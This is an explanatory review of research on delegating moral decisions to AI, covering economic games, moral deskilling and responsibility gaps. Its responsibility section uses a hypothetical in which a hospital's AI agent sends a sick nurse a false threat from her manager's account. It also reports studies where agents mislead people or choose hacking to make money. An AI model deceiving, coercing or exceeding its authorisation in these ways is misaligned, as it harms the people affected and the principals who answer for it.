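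### When delegation makes people more generous

An AI agent can give the person it acts for moral cover even when it decides very little. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a stranger who had no say in the split (a dictator game). People could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. Although this made the experiment take much longer, about 35% of people chose it, and they gave significantly less than the others. A comparison group used an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, to isolate the effect of seeing the AI as an agent.

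People who chose to involve ChatGPT may already have differed from those who didn't. Those who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, which doesn't fit the obvious explanation that selfish people chose it. Tontrup and Sprigman think such people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. Whether they can really share it is a question about who deserves blame afterwards. When deliberating, they seem to have recognised the moral reason to give and found a way to feel it less.

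*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite effect in a different game. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts zero, two or four units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. Two units per player per round would be exactly enough, but each player would prefer the others to pay.

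When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups (66.7%) reached the target. When each player chose one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups (87%) did, and when players set the program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 (87.5%) did. The difference could easily be due to chance, since two more successes among the 12 groups without delegation would have raised their rate to 83%. Those 12 groups also came from an earlier experiment.

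If the effect is real, it probably comes from commitment. People playing for themselves often start by giving two units, then cut back when they see others giving less, while a program sticks to the plan. Fernández Domingos and colleagues argue that this protects players from both the temptation to let others pay and the fear of being taken advantage of. In the dice game, by contrast, having to act in the moment kept people honest, because they disliked typing a false number. Delegation removes the choice made in the moment from both games, which is good or bad depending on what people would have chosen.

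Incentives may also matter. Cheating at dice always earned players more money, whereas a player who chose a program that never contributed risked losing everything along with the group. The programs in the group game also followed precise rules, so players could not use a vague goal to obscure what they were choosing. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

Earlier work by de Melo and colleagues, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues discuss, suggests that planning ahead may matter more than delegating to a machine. In one of those experiments, people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent, and just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in every situation. But the participants who wrote explicit rules for the dice game had also planned ahead, and they were less honest than those who reported for themselves. Planning seems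 to help when people intend to behave well but expect to waver.

In this respect, delegation can support moral agency. Someone who chooses a generous program has deliberated about what to do and made it harder to back out, like a person who hands over their car keys before drinking. But the benefit in the group game disappeared when three people played alongside three programs taken from successful groups. Only 68.8% of those mixed groups reached the target.

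### An AI that can only cooperate

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model mathematically what might happen when some people bind themselves in this way and others don't. Two strangers play a game once. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3, and if both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect, because defecting gives them more whatever the other person does. The rest are "conditional cooperators", who get extra satisfaction worth b = 3 from mutual cooperation and therefore value it at 6. Neither player can see which type the other is.

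Suppose first that there is no AI, and a conditional cooperator believes that the stranger will cooperate with probability *q*. Then

value of cooperating = 6*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 6*q*

value of defecting = 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 4*q* + 1

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 6*q* ≥ 4*q* + 1, which means *q* ≥ 1/2. Since only conditional cooperators cooperate, *q* can't be larger than their share of the population, *x*. So cooperation is possible only if they make up at least half. If they make up 40%, everyone defects and gets 1, including those who would have liked to cooperate.

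Now suppose that everyone acts through an AI and can see which kind the other person has chosen. An ordinary AI can cooperate or defect, as its user prefers. A "moral AI" can only cooperate. A conditional cooperator who meets a user of the moral AI knows that cooperation is safe, and so cooperates. The first person to adopt the moral AI therefore gains 5 when they meet a conditional cooperator (6 instead of 1) and loses 1 when they meet a selfish person (0 instead of 1). Adopting it is worthwhile if

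5*x* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/6

The moral AI makes some cooperation possible when conditional cooperators' share of the population, *x*, is between a sixth and a half. Not all of them adopt it, because those who keep an ordinary AI can cooperate safely with those who have switched. In this range, the fraction of conditional cooperators who adopt it is 1 − (1 − *x*)/(5*x*), which is 70% when *x* is 0.4.

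Selfish people keep the ordinary AI and collect 5 whenever they meet someone with the moral AI. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more gradually becomes more common, as could happen if people imitate those who do well. Only the payoffs count here, not the extra satisfaction. Ao and Wu's formulas give these averages.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Fraction of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
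|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, both types earn more than the payoff of 1 they would each get without the moral AI, but selfish people gain far more. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, and fewer of them find the moral AI worth using. Their share stops falling at one sixth, when nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40%, because both types would have earned the same. So although the moral AI can only do good, it increases cooperation only temporarily, and it permanently reduces the number of people who want to cooperate.

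This effect is weaker if the moral AI is less visible. If people could see which AI a stranger was using only 80% of the time, the decline would stop at about 21%. A slightly unreliable moral AI would strengthen the effect, because users could sometimes defect and it would stay attractive for longer. If the restriction failed 10% of the time, the decline would continue to about 16%.

### When people can refuse to deal

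Selfish people do well in this model because nobody can refuse to interact with them. Ao and Wu therefore consider what happens if people can decline after seeing the other person's AI. Suppose both people get 0.5 if either declines, which is worse than mutual defection but better than being exploited.

There is now a stable outcome in which everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it too, because switching to an ordinary AI would cut their payoff from 3 to 0.5. Everyone earns the same, so conditional cooperators do not become rarer.

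But the right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. If conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population, the original pattern of exploitation is also stable. Some users of ordinary AI are conditional cooperators who would cooperate with a user of the moral AI, so dealing with users of ordinary AI is still worthwhile on average. Refusal can even cause harm where the moral AI previously had no effect. Suppose that conditional cooperators make up 10% of the population, and they all use the moral AI and refuse everyone else. They get 3 from each other but only 0.5 from the other 90%, an average of 0.75. Selfish people mostly meet each other and average 0.95. Refusal prevents the decline only if nearly everyone expects nearly everyone else to insist on the moral AI, and nothing in the model ensures that they will.

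The model leaves out reputation, repeated dealings and punishment, all of which help cooperative people in real life. It also assumes that each person's preferences stay fixed during an interaction, so it doesn't describe anyone's conscience weakening through disuse. Its most realistic lesson may be that, before dealing with an agent, others need to know what it is unable to do, so that they can refuse one that is free to cheat. Ao and Wu note that the Agent2Agent protocol, an emerging standard for communication between agents, requires an agent to disclose such things as its provider and capabilities. The protocol does not yet certify what the agent is unable to do.

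## Whether moral skill declines without practice

A hospital that lets an AI agent report dosing errors spares its nurses some awkward decisions but also gives them less practice at making them. Some philosophers expect this kind of change to cause *moral deskilling*, a loss of skill at moral perception and judgement through lack of practice. People might then become worse at the decisions they still have to make, even if they had good reason to hand over each of the others.

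### Vallor's argument

Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, borrowed the idea from the sociology of work. In 1974, Harry Braverman argued that machines and new management methods had absorbed the know-how of craftsmen and left most workers with simpler jobs and less control over them. Vallor thinks technology could affect moral skills in a similar way. Her argument has three premises:

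1. Practical wisdom, or the ability to judge well what to do, depends on moral skills such as noticing what a situation calls for.
2. People develop these skills only by using them repeatedly in real situations.
3. Automation removes many of those situations.

Automation can therefore leave people with less practical wisdom, unless they get enough practice elsewhere. Vallor gives automated weapons as one example. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) quotes her view that nobody can acquire courage or discipline in a classroom or a simulator. Vallor asks what wisdom future soldiers could bring to supervising autonomous weapons if they have no experience of war themselves.

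Those soldiers would never acquire the skill in the first place. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning* calls this "never-skilling". A nurse with twenty years' experience might become worse at handling dosing errors after the hospital installs its agent, while a student who trains alongside the agent might never learn to handle them.

Vallor doesn't think decline is inevitable. Industrial automation also created new skilled jobs, and she believes technology could raise moral skill too. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a project description from the Australian National University, suggests that if robots ordered the groceries and cooked the meals, parents could be more involved with their children. They could also spend the time on their phones. Vallor doubts that market and cultural forces currently favour the better outcome.

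### What practice has to provide

Hovd questions whether practical wisdom rests on a separate set of skills. Aristotle held that a virtuous act requires knowledge, the right motive and a stable character, but this doesn't show that virtue depends on moral skills. As Hovd accepts, the objection does little to weaken Vallor's argument. Aristotle also thought that people acquire the virtues themselves through habit, so Vallor can make the same argument about virtues without mentioning skills.

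It is harder to say how much practice people need. Humanising Machine Intelligence argues that good moral judgement requires sensitivity to the morally important features of a situation, which people are unlikely to have without much experience. They therefore probably could not learn moral judgement purely intellectually, as they might learn history.

Moral skill does seem to require experience, but experience alone isn't enough. Greene's point about intuitions suggests that practice also needs good feedback. A nurse who decides alone for twenty years and never hears how the cases turned out may become more confident without becoming wiser. So how much people lose through automation depends on how much they were learning before.

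### Attention as a moral skill

Practice may matter most for noticing, since people cannot weigh a consideration they have overlooked. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue that paying attention well is a moral skill, which involves what a person attends to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. A babysitter who is too absorbed in a phone to listen out for the child is negligent, even if the child sleeps all evening. A swimmer who sees a child drowning but responds slowly because they are still thinking about their lap time has noticed the child but paid too little attention.

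Schuster and Lazar compare moral skill to a bicycle mechanic's skill. Both have standards of success, improve with practice and depend on the tools available. A mechanic sees worn gear teeth that will make the chain skip, where a beginner sees interlocking pieces of metal. Similarly, a small child may stare at someone in a wheelchair, while most adults have learned from other people's reactions how to be considerate without staring.

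Schuster and Lazar are concerned about recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on online platforms. Platforms mostly design these systems to keep users engaged, so celebrity gossip may crowd out a depressed friend's post about her divorce. Better recommendations would not entirely solve the problem, because someone who reads the friend's posts only when they appear, and forgets her when they stop, isn't attending to her out of friendship. Schuster and Lazar suspect that people who let a feed direct their attention for hours a day become worse at directing it themselves, perhaps offline as well.

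Schuster and Lazar acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and correlational. One study they cite found that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, but distractible people may be more drawn to using media this way. They also cite research showing that drivers of partly automated cars tend to stop monitoring the road closely enough to step in when the car fails. This does not show that the drivers have become less able to pay attention. Schuster and Lazar point out that the major platforms don't give independent researchers the access they would need to run better experiments.

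### Whether ordinary life provides enough practice

Hovd's strongest objection is that people can learn moral skills in one part of life and use them in another. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the advancing troops and fleeing civilians. Vallor treats him as a model of moral skill in war. Hovd suggests Thompson may have learned that skill from his family in Georgia, which valued integrity and denounced racism, and from the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal church. Most soldiers see too little combat to build good moral habits from it alone. And if people could learn to judge war only through war, civilian control of the army would be hard to justify.

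Thompson is only one man, though, and many of the soldiers who did the killing presumably also came from decent families and went to church. A good upbringing may be necessary for acting as he did, but far from sufficient.

Automating one type of decision would not do much harm to someone's moral agency as a whole, whether or not moral skill transfers well between settings. If it transfers well, a nurse who no longer handles dosing errors can stay in practice by keeping promises and settling family quarrels. If it transfers badly, the nurse may get worse at judging dosing errors but will be no worse a parent or friend. Schuster and Lazar accept that moral skill may be specific to a context, which is in tension with their worry that bad habits of attention will spread from online life to everything else.

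Moral skill would decline generally only if AI took over decisions in most areas of life. That is easier to imagine now than when Vallor was writing about weapons. According to figures cited by Schuster and Lazar, the average internet user spends over six and a half hours a day online, and people already ask chatbots for verdicts on their partners and friends. But someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a quarrel still has to face the other person, see how they react and decide what to say next. Most adults probably still get a lot of moral practice. Children who consult a chatbot about every quarrel from an early age might get much less. Deliberate training could replace some of the practice they miss, and *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) tried out moral exercises for people who oversee AI.

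### Hovd's alternative

Hovd thinks that if AI causes moral deskilling in the armed forces, the most likely source is a change in the institution rather than in anyone's character. Skills depend on their surroundings. When American college basketball banned dunking from 1967 to 1976, a player who excelled at it could still jump as high as before but lost an advantage. New technology can similarly change the conditions under which people make moral decisions.

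Hovd's main example is drone warfare. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out many more of them. The Obama administration defended the strikes partly by arguing that they were nothing new, since the country had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that the administration ignored scale. Armed drones constantly circling above a population raise different moral questions from an occasional strike. No single operator can see this difference. Leaders are therefore most at risk of deskilling, because they are responsible for the whole campaign but may still be judging it one strike at a time.

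Suppose a hospital ward manager used to receive one incident report a month and took each seriously, because a nurse had thought it worth writing. An AI agent now files two hundred a month. The manager is as conscientious as ever, but can't read all two hundred as carefully.

This kind of failure is plausible, and it can happen much faster than a decline in character. "Deskilling" may not be the right word for it, since the manager has not lost any ability and could learn a new routine. Hovd is also fairly unconcerned about moral knowledge moving from professionals into rules and technology, provided that the institution as a whole retains it. Thompson's case suggests a reason for more concern, because the institution around him had failed catastrophically and it took an individual with his own moral judgement to recognise that. Humanising Machine Intelligence adds that moral norms change,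 while AI systems trained on past decisions tend to reproduce past values, so people need enough skill to know when a system needs correcting.

### Direct evidence

Hardly anyone has measured whether people lose moral skill by relying on AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI, and they relied heavily on self-reports. On moral deskilling, the review found mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews. The one empirical study it describes on the subject, from a classroom, found a modest link between AI and students' development, which is far from showing that anyone's moral judgement got worse. Žnidarič and colleagues were looking specifically for harms, so a lack of interest in finding evidence is unlikely to explain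 the shortage.

The experiments on chatbots and moral views show that a conversation can change people's verdicts, but they don't show that it makes people less able to reach a good verdict alone. The case for moral deskilling therefore rests mainly on evidence about other skills.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma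 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Doctors inspect the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, and busier doctors may have hurried, but Zhou notes that the study did not report withdrawal times.

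Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Perhaps their skills had declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it, or perhaps the later patients were healthier. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

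Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average. To rule out other causes of a gradual decline, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. But that also makes it surprising that AI would erode their skills within three months. The doctors may instead have become less motivated or less focused on the days without AI, a possibility the researchers also raise.

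Other evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Sinonquel's editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' diagnoses and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

### Learning and giving up

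Randomised experiments deal with some of these problems. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 American participants in total. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems unaided. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly.

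| Results on the final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

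How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the results can't show a lasting loss of skill. The group without AI had just practised on about a dozen problems that many in the AI group had let the chatbot solve, so much of the difference may come from practice the AI users missed rather than ability they lost. Some AI users may also have done worse because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot's help.

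Liu and colleagues describe two randomised trials from 2025 that used real coursework. Bastani and colleagues found that high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, though a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. Barcaui found that undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework did worse later. Together these studies are good evidence that people learn less when AI does the exercises for them. The evidence that AI erodes skills people already have is weaker.

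### From fractions to moral judgement

These results may not extend to morality, for two reasons. People seldom get feedback on a moral decision as clear as the answer to a fraction problem, so they may learn less from moral practice and lose less by giving it up. Doctors also practise honesty and tact almost everywhere, but colonoscopy only at work, so AI may displace a smaller share of their moral practice.

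In one respect, though, the results may matter more for morality than for fractions. If the Polish doctors only stopped looking as hard, they still had their skill, and a reminder might have restored their performance. But on Vallor's account, a virtuous person knows how to act well and reliably does so out of concern for what is good. A nurse who could spot a missing dose but no longer bothers to check has lost something morally important. Likewise, people who get used to instant answers may give up sooner on hard moral questions, which often have no answer to look up. Nobody has shown that Liu and colleagues' findings about skipped problems extend to moral questions.

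### How to test the claim directly

Humanising Machine Intelligence proposes an experiment in which people make moral decisions alone, make them jointly with an automated system, or leave them entirely to the system. They then get a chance to cheat on another task. If automation weakens moral skill, those who left the decisions to the system should cheat more.

This would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't quite test for deskilling, because people often cheat while knowing it is wrong, and an effect that appears within minutes may be gone by the next day.

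A longer study could follow nursing students for a year. Each week they would consider a simulated ward case, and researchers would randomly assign them to decide alone, decide after reading an AI's recommendation, or watch an AI decide. All three groups would then find out what happened to the patient. A fourth group would do unrelated coursework, to show how much students change without these cases. Everyone would take similar tests without AI at the start, at the end and six months later.

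The tests would have to be the same for every group. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. Since the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, the gap can't be attributed to AI. The study would also need roughly 400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment (0.2 standard deviations).

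Moral skill is hard to measure because people disagree about the right answers, but researchers could avoid some of that disagreement. To test whether students notice problems, they could give them a patient's file with a missing dose that nobody has pointed out. To test how students weigh considerations, they could use pairs of cases that differ in one important fact, such as whether a colleague has made the same mistake before, and see whether the students' reasons take account of it. They could test whether students act on their judgement by giving them a chance to cheat. Adding cases about friends and family would show whether any effect spreads beyond the ward.

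If the students who watched the AI improved less than those who decided alone, that would be evidence of never-skilling. To test for deskilling, the researchers would have to repeat the study with experienced nurses and check whether their scores fell. Hovd's theory needs a different design, because tests of individuals could show no decline while the institution made worse decisions. Researchers would have to assign whole wards to use AI or not, and compare how well the wards dealt with their errors.

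Finding no effect among the students might not persuade Vallor. She thinks soldiers can't learn courage in a simulator, and could say that nursing students who decide simulated cases alone aren't getting real moral practice either.

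## Who is responsible when AI shapes a decision

People can get out of practice at making a kind of decision, or delegate it entirely, and still be responsible for the result. Suppose a ward manager asks an AI agent to make sure the night shift is fully staffed, then goes home. Ruth, a nurse on the ward, is off sick with pneumonia. The agent emails her from the manager's account, falsely claiming she will lose her job if she doesn't come in. Ruth comes in, collapses during the shift and spends a week in hospital.

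People often confuse the questions of who is responsible for this, who feels responsible and who gets blamed, but the answers can differ. The manager might feel terrible without having done anything wrong. Ruth's colleagues might blame the manager because they don't know who else was involved, while the person most at fault is an engineer who has never heard of Ruth. Experiments can measure how responsible people feel and whom they blame, but they can't establish who is responsible.

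### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible when AI shapes a decision. In 2004, he pointed out that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict its behavior. But a machine that learns may behave in ways neither could have predicted. If people are responsible only for what they know about and control, neither is responsible for that behavior, and the machine isn't the sort of thing that could be. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. He thought society would have to accept such gaps or give up learning machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

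Ruth's case seems to fit what Luciano Floridi calls "responsibility evaporation", which Giessler (2026) explains in lecture slides. Everyone has a little responsibility, but nobody has enough for it to have any effect. The manager wanted a full shift and never saw the threatening email. The hospital's IT department allowed the agent to send messages, but had no threats in mind. The company that built the agent didn't write the email.

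How convincing this is depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Nobody could have predicted the exact email, but a well-informed manager could have predicted that an agent with a vague goal might mislead someone, as most of the agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulated workplace did. The law has long dealt with animals whose general behavior is predictable even when their specific acts are not. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a group at Harvard wants to classify AI agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent.

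*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) objects to how people use the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without step-by-step instructions, while Kantian philosophers use it for someone who can give themselves moral laws. The agent is autonomous only in the engineers' sense, so calling its email an autonomous decision distracts from the people who chose its goals and permissions. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't close the gap, because every step that led to the email may trace back to a human choice without any of those choices having been wrong.

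A more promising approach is to look at the decision to delegate. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* makes a comparison with pilots, who are not to blame if a malfunctioning autopilot causes a crash, but may be to blame for handing over control in conditions where they knew it made mistakes. Similarly, the manager may be blameless for the email but at fault for giving the agent this task, for example after ignoring a warning that the agent put pressure on staff. That would be what Holly Smith calls a benighting act. If there was no such warning, the responsibility gap remains.

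### Four gaps, and two replies

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that AI can create four different gaps, and that Matthias's argument mainly concerns one of them. In Ruth's case, they would be:

- a *culpability gap*, if nobody deserves blame for her collapse;
- a *moral accountability gap*, if the manager can't explain the email to her because they don't understand why the agent sent it;
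- a *public accountability gap*, if the hospital can't explain it to a public inquiry;
- an *active responsibility gap*, if nobody saw it as their job to consider what the agent might write to people on sick leave.

These gaps can occur separately. If the manager had ignored a warning, they would be to blame but might still be unable to explain the email. A perfect record of what the agent did might allow an explanation without showing that anyone was at fault. The active responsibility gap is perhaps the most important, because people can close it before anyone gets hurt.

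Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems for *meaningful human control*, which builds on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person should understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. If an agent would send the same threat no matter how ill Ruth was, it does not respond to the relevant reasons.

Daniel Tigard, also writing in 2021, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Shoemaker's distinctions suggest how it might adapt. Ruth can demand an explanation from the manager, resent the hospital's lack of regard for her, and conclude that the company behind the agent is reckless. She can also insist that someone correct the agent, much as adults correct a child who is not yet fully responsible.

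That covers most of what Ruth might reasonably want. But if she wants the person who threatened her to feel guilty, there may be no such person. Tigard's argument makes the responsibility gap look smaller and easier to live with, but probably doesn't remove it.

John Danaher accepted in 2022 that there are responsibility gaps, and argued that we should sometimes welcome them. Some choices are tragic, because every option sacrifices something important. People who make such choices may suffer for it, deceive themselves about what they gave up, or pass the choice to someone else, who then suffers instead. A machine could make the choice and spare people these harms, but only if we don't insist on finding a person to blame afterwards.

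This doesn't excuse the email, since lying to a sick nurse wasn't a tragic choice. Danaher's argument would fit better if the agent had to call in one of three exhausted nurses, each with a good reason to stay at home, and chose fairly. Even then, the nurse it chose might want to know why. A manager who never has to make these painful choices may also be slower to ask why the ward is always short of staff.

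### Tracing responsibility through an agent's workflow

All of these views assume that we know what happened, which may be hard to establish. Suppose the manager's agent passed the job to a scheduling agent, which used another company's messaging tool to write to Ruth. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes how logs can fail in such cases. The log might record that the scheduling agent used the messaging tool but not that the manager's agent had started the task, so an investigator could identify only the last step. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which investigators can recover the full chain, and how far back they can trace actions on average.

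Someone outside the hospital might not even know whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to link a harmful agent to its operator when the agent runs on a vendor's language model. The method is to plant distinctive content for the agent to read and then detect the traces.

Even a complete record doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes doing this with numbers. For each party *p*, harm *ω* and dimension of responsibility *d*, it defines a score

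*R*[*p*, *ω*, *d*], between 0 and 1

and gives each dimension a weight. Suppose that for Ruth's collapse, the hospital scores 0.7 on oversight and 0.1 on design, while the company that built the agent scores 0.1 and 0.7. If oversight has a weight of 0.6 and design 0.4, the weighted totals are

hospital: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

company: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34

Swapping the weights would make the company more responsible than the hospital. Good records can help justify the scores, but choosing the weights is a moral judgement. The proposal at least asks people to write the weights down so that others can dispute them.

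*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, offers courts a more practical approach. It follows the interaction step by step to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. This replaces the usual choice between treating the AI as a tool, which makes the user fully responsible, and treating it as a product, which makes the company responsible. The manager authorised the agent to fill the shift, and so presumably to contact staff. It is doubtful whether that included staff on sick leave, and it certainly didn't include threatening them.

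This works less well when the instruction is vague. "Make sure the shift is staffed" could authorise very little or almost anything. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal, so a rule that excused users for whatever they didn't specify would encourage vaguer instructions.

### Who feels responsible

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked military cadets to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, considering whether enemies were present on the battlefield and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets made these decisions without AI, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in morally challenging trials. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, but an implicit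 measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of making something happen by acting, rose in the morally challenging trials.

Psychologists usually take this implicit measure by asking participants to press a key, which makes something happen a fraction of a second later, and then estimate the delay. People tend to judge the delay to be shorter when they chose to press the key than when something moved their finger for them, so researchers treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* used such estimates in an experiment where people either decided freely whether to give someone a painful shock or followed orders. Participants estimated the delay after each action, but rated their responsibility for the episode as a whole.

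People can't easily adjust these estimates to make themselves look good, which is an advantage over asking them directly. But it is less clear what they measure. Some psychologists think the estimates reflect a belief that one event caused another, which people can hold about a machine's actions as well as their own.

The cadets' results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different comparisons. Implicit agency was higher in morally challenging trials than in other trials, while reported responsibility was lower with AI than without it. A cadet facing a hard choice might be closely engaged in pressing the key and still conclude afterwards that the AI had shared in the decision. *The effect of military training* describes implicit and explicit measures as reflecting different levels at which people represent their own actions, so the two need not move together. Neither measure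 shows how responsible the cadets really were, because if the decision to attack was theirs, feeling less responsible for it did not make them less responsible.

Feeling responsible still matters, because it gives people more reason to check. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026) describes an experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues in which 813 managers looked for errors in the same documents, labelled as the work of an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Overall, the label had no significant effect on how many errors they found. But in organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, managers who thought an "AI employee" had written the documents assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less accountability and found 17% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had. They also asked for further review more often. The researchers had not planned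 this as their main comparison, so the result may be partly due to chance.

Some people may use AI because it lets them feel less responsible. In Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment, people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it in dividing the $10. This is a correlation, and some may have decided that the AI was responsible after using it.

### Who gets the blame

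Even if people feel less responsible when they work with AI, observers may hold them more responsible. In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. Nothing indicated which of them was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a 100-point scale and gave the human roughly 7 to 13 points more when the partner was an AI, whether they imagined themselves in the team or judged somebody else.

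People did not take all the blame, though. In the first study, they gave themselves an average of 47.8 points, about half the blame, when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague, so they blamed a colleague more than an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues think an even split would have been correct in both cases, because participants had no reason to blame either member. But if an AI can't be morally responsible, someone else may have to take its half, and the scale did not let participants assign it to the bank or the AI's developer.

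People blame an AI when they know it made the harmful choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts. They varied who chose the goal of getting money and who chose hacking as the means. Participants separately rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | User's blame | AI's blame |
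|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and hacking | 49 | 73 |
| As in the second scenario, but with the AI described as a language model and a separate tool | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

Describing the AI as two components cut the user's blame rating from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants were not forced to blame the user less. In another experiment, adding a developer who had failed to run safety tests also lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. SmarterArticles mentions a theoretical paper in the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an agent's workflow. Carro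 and Lagnado's results suggest that the user's blame, at least, can diminish in this way.

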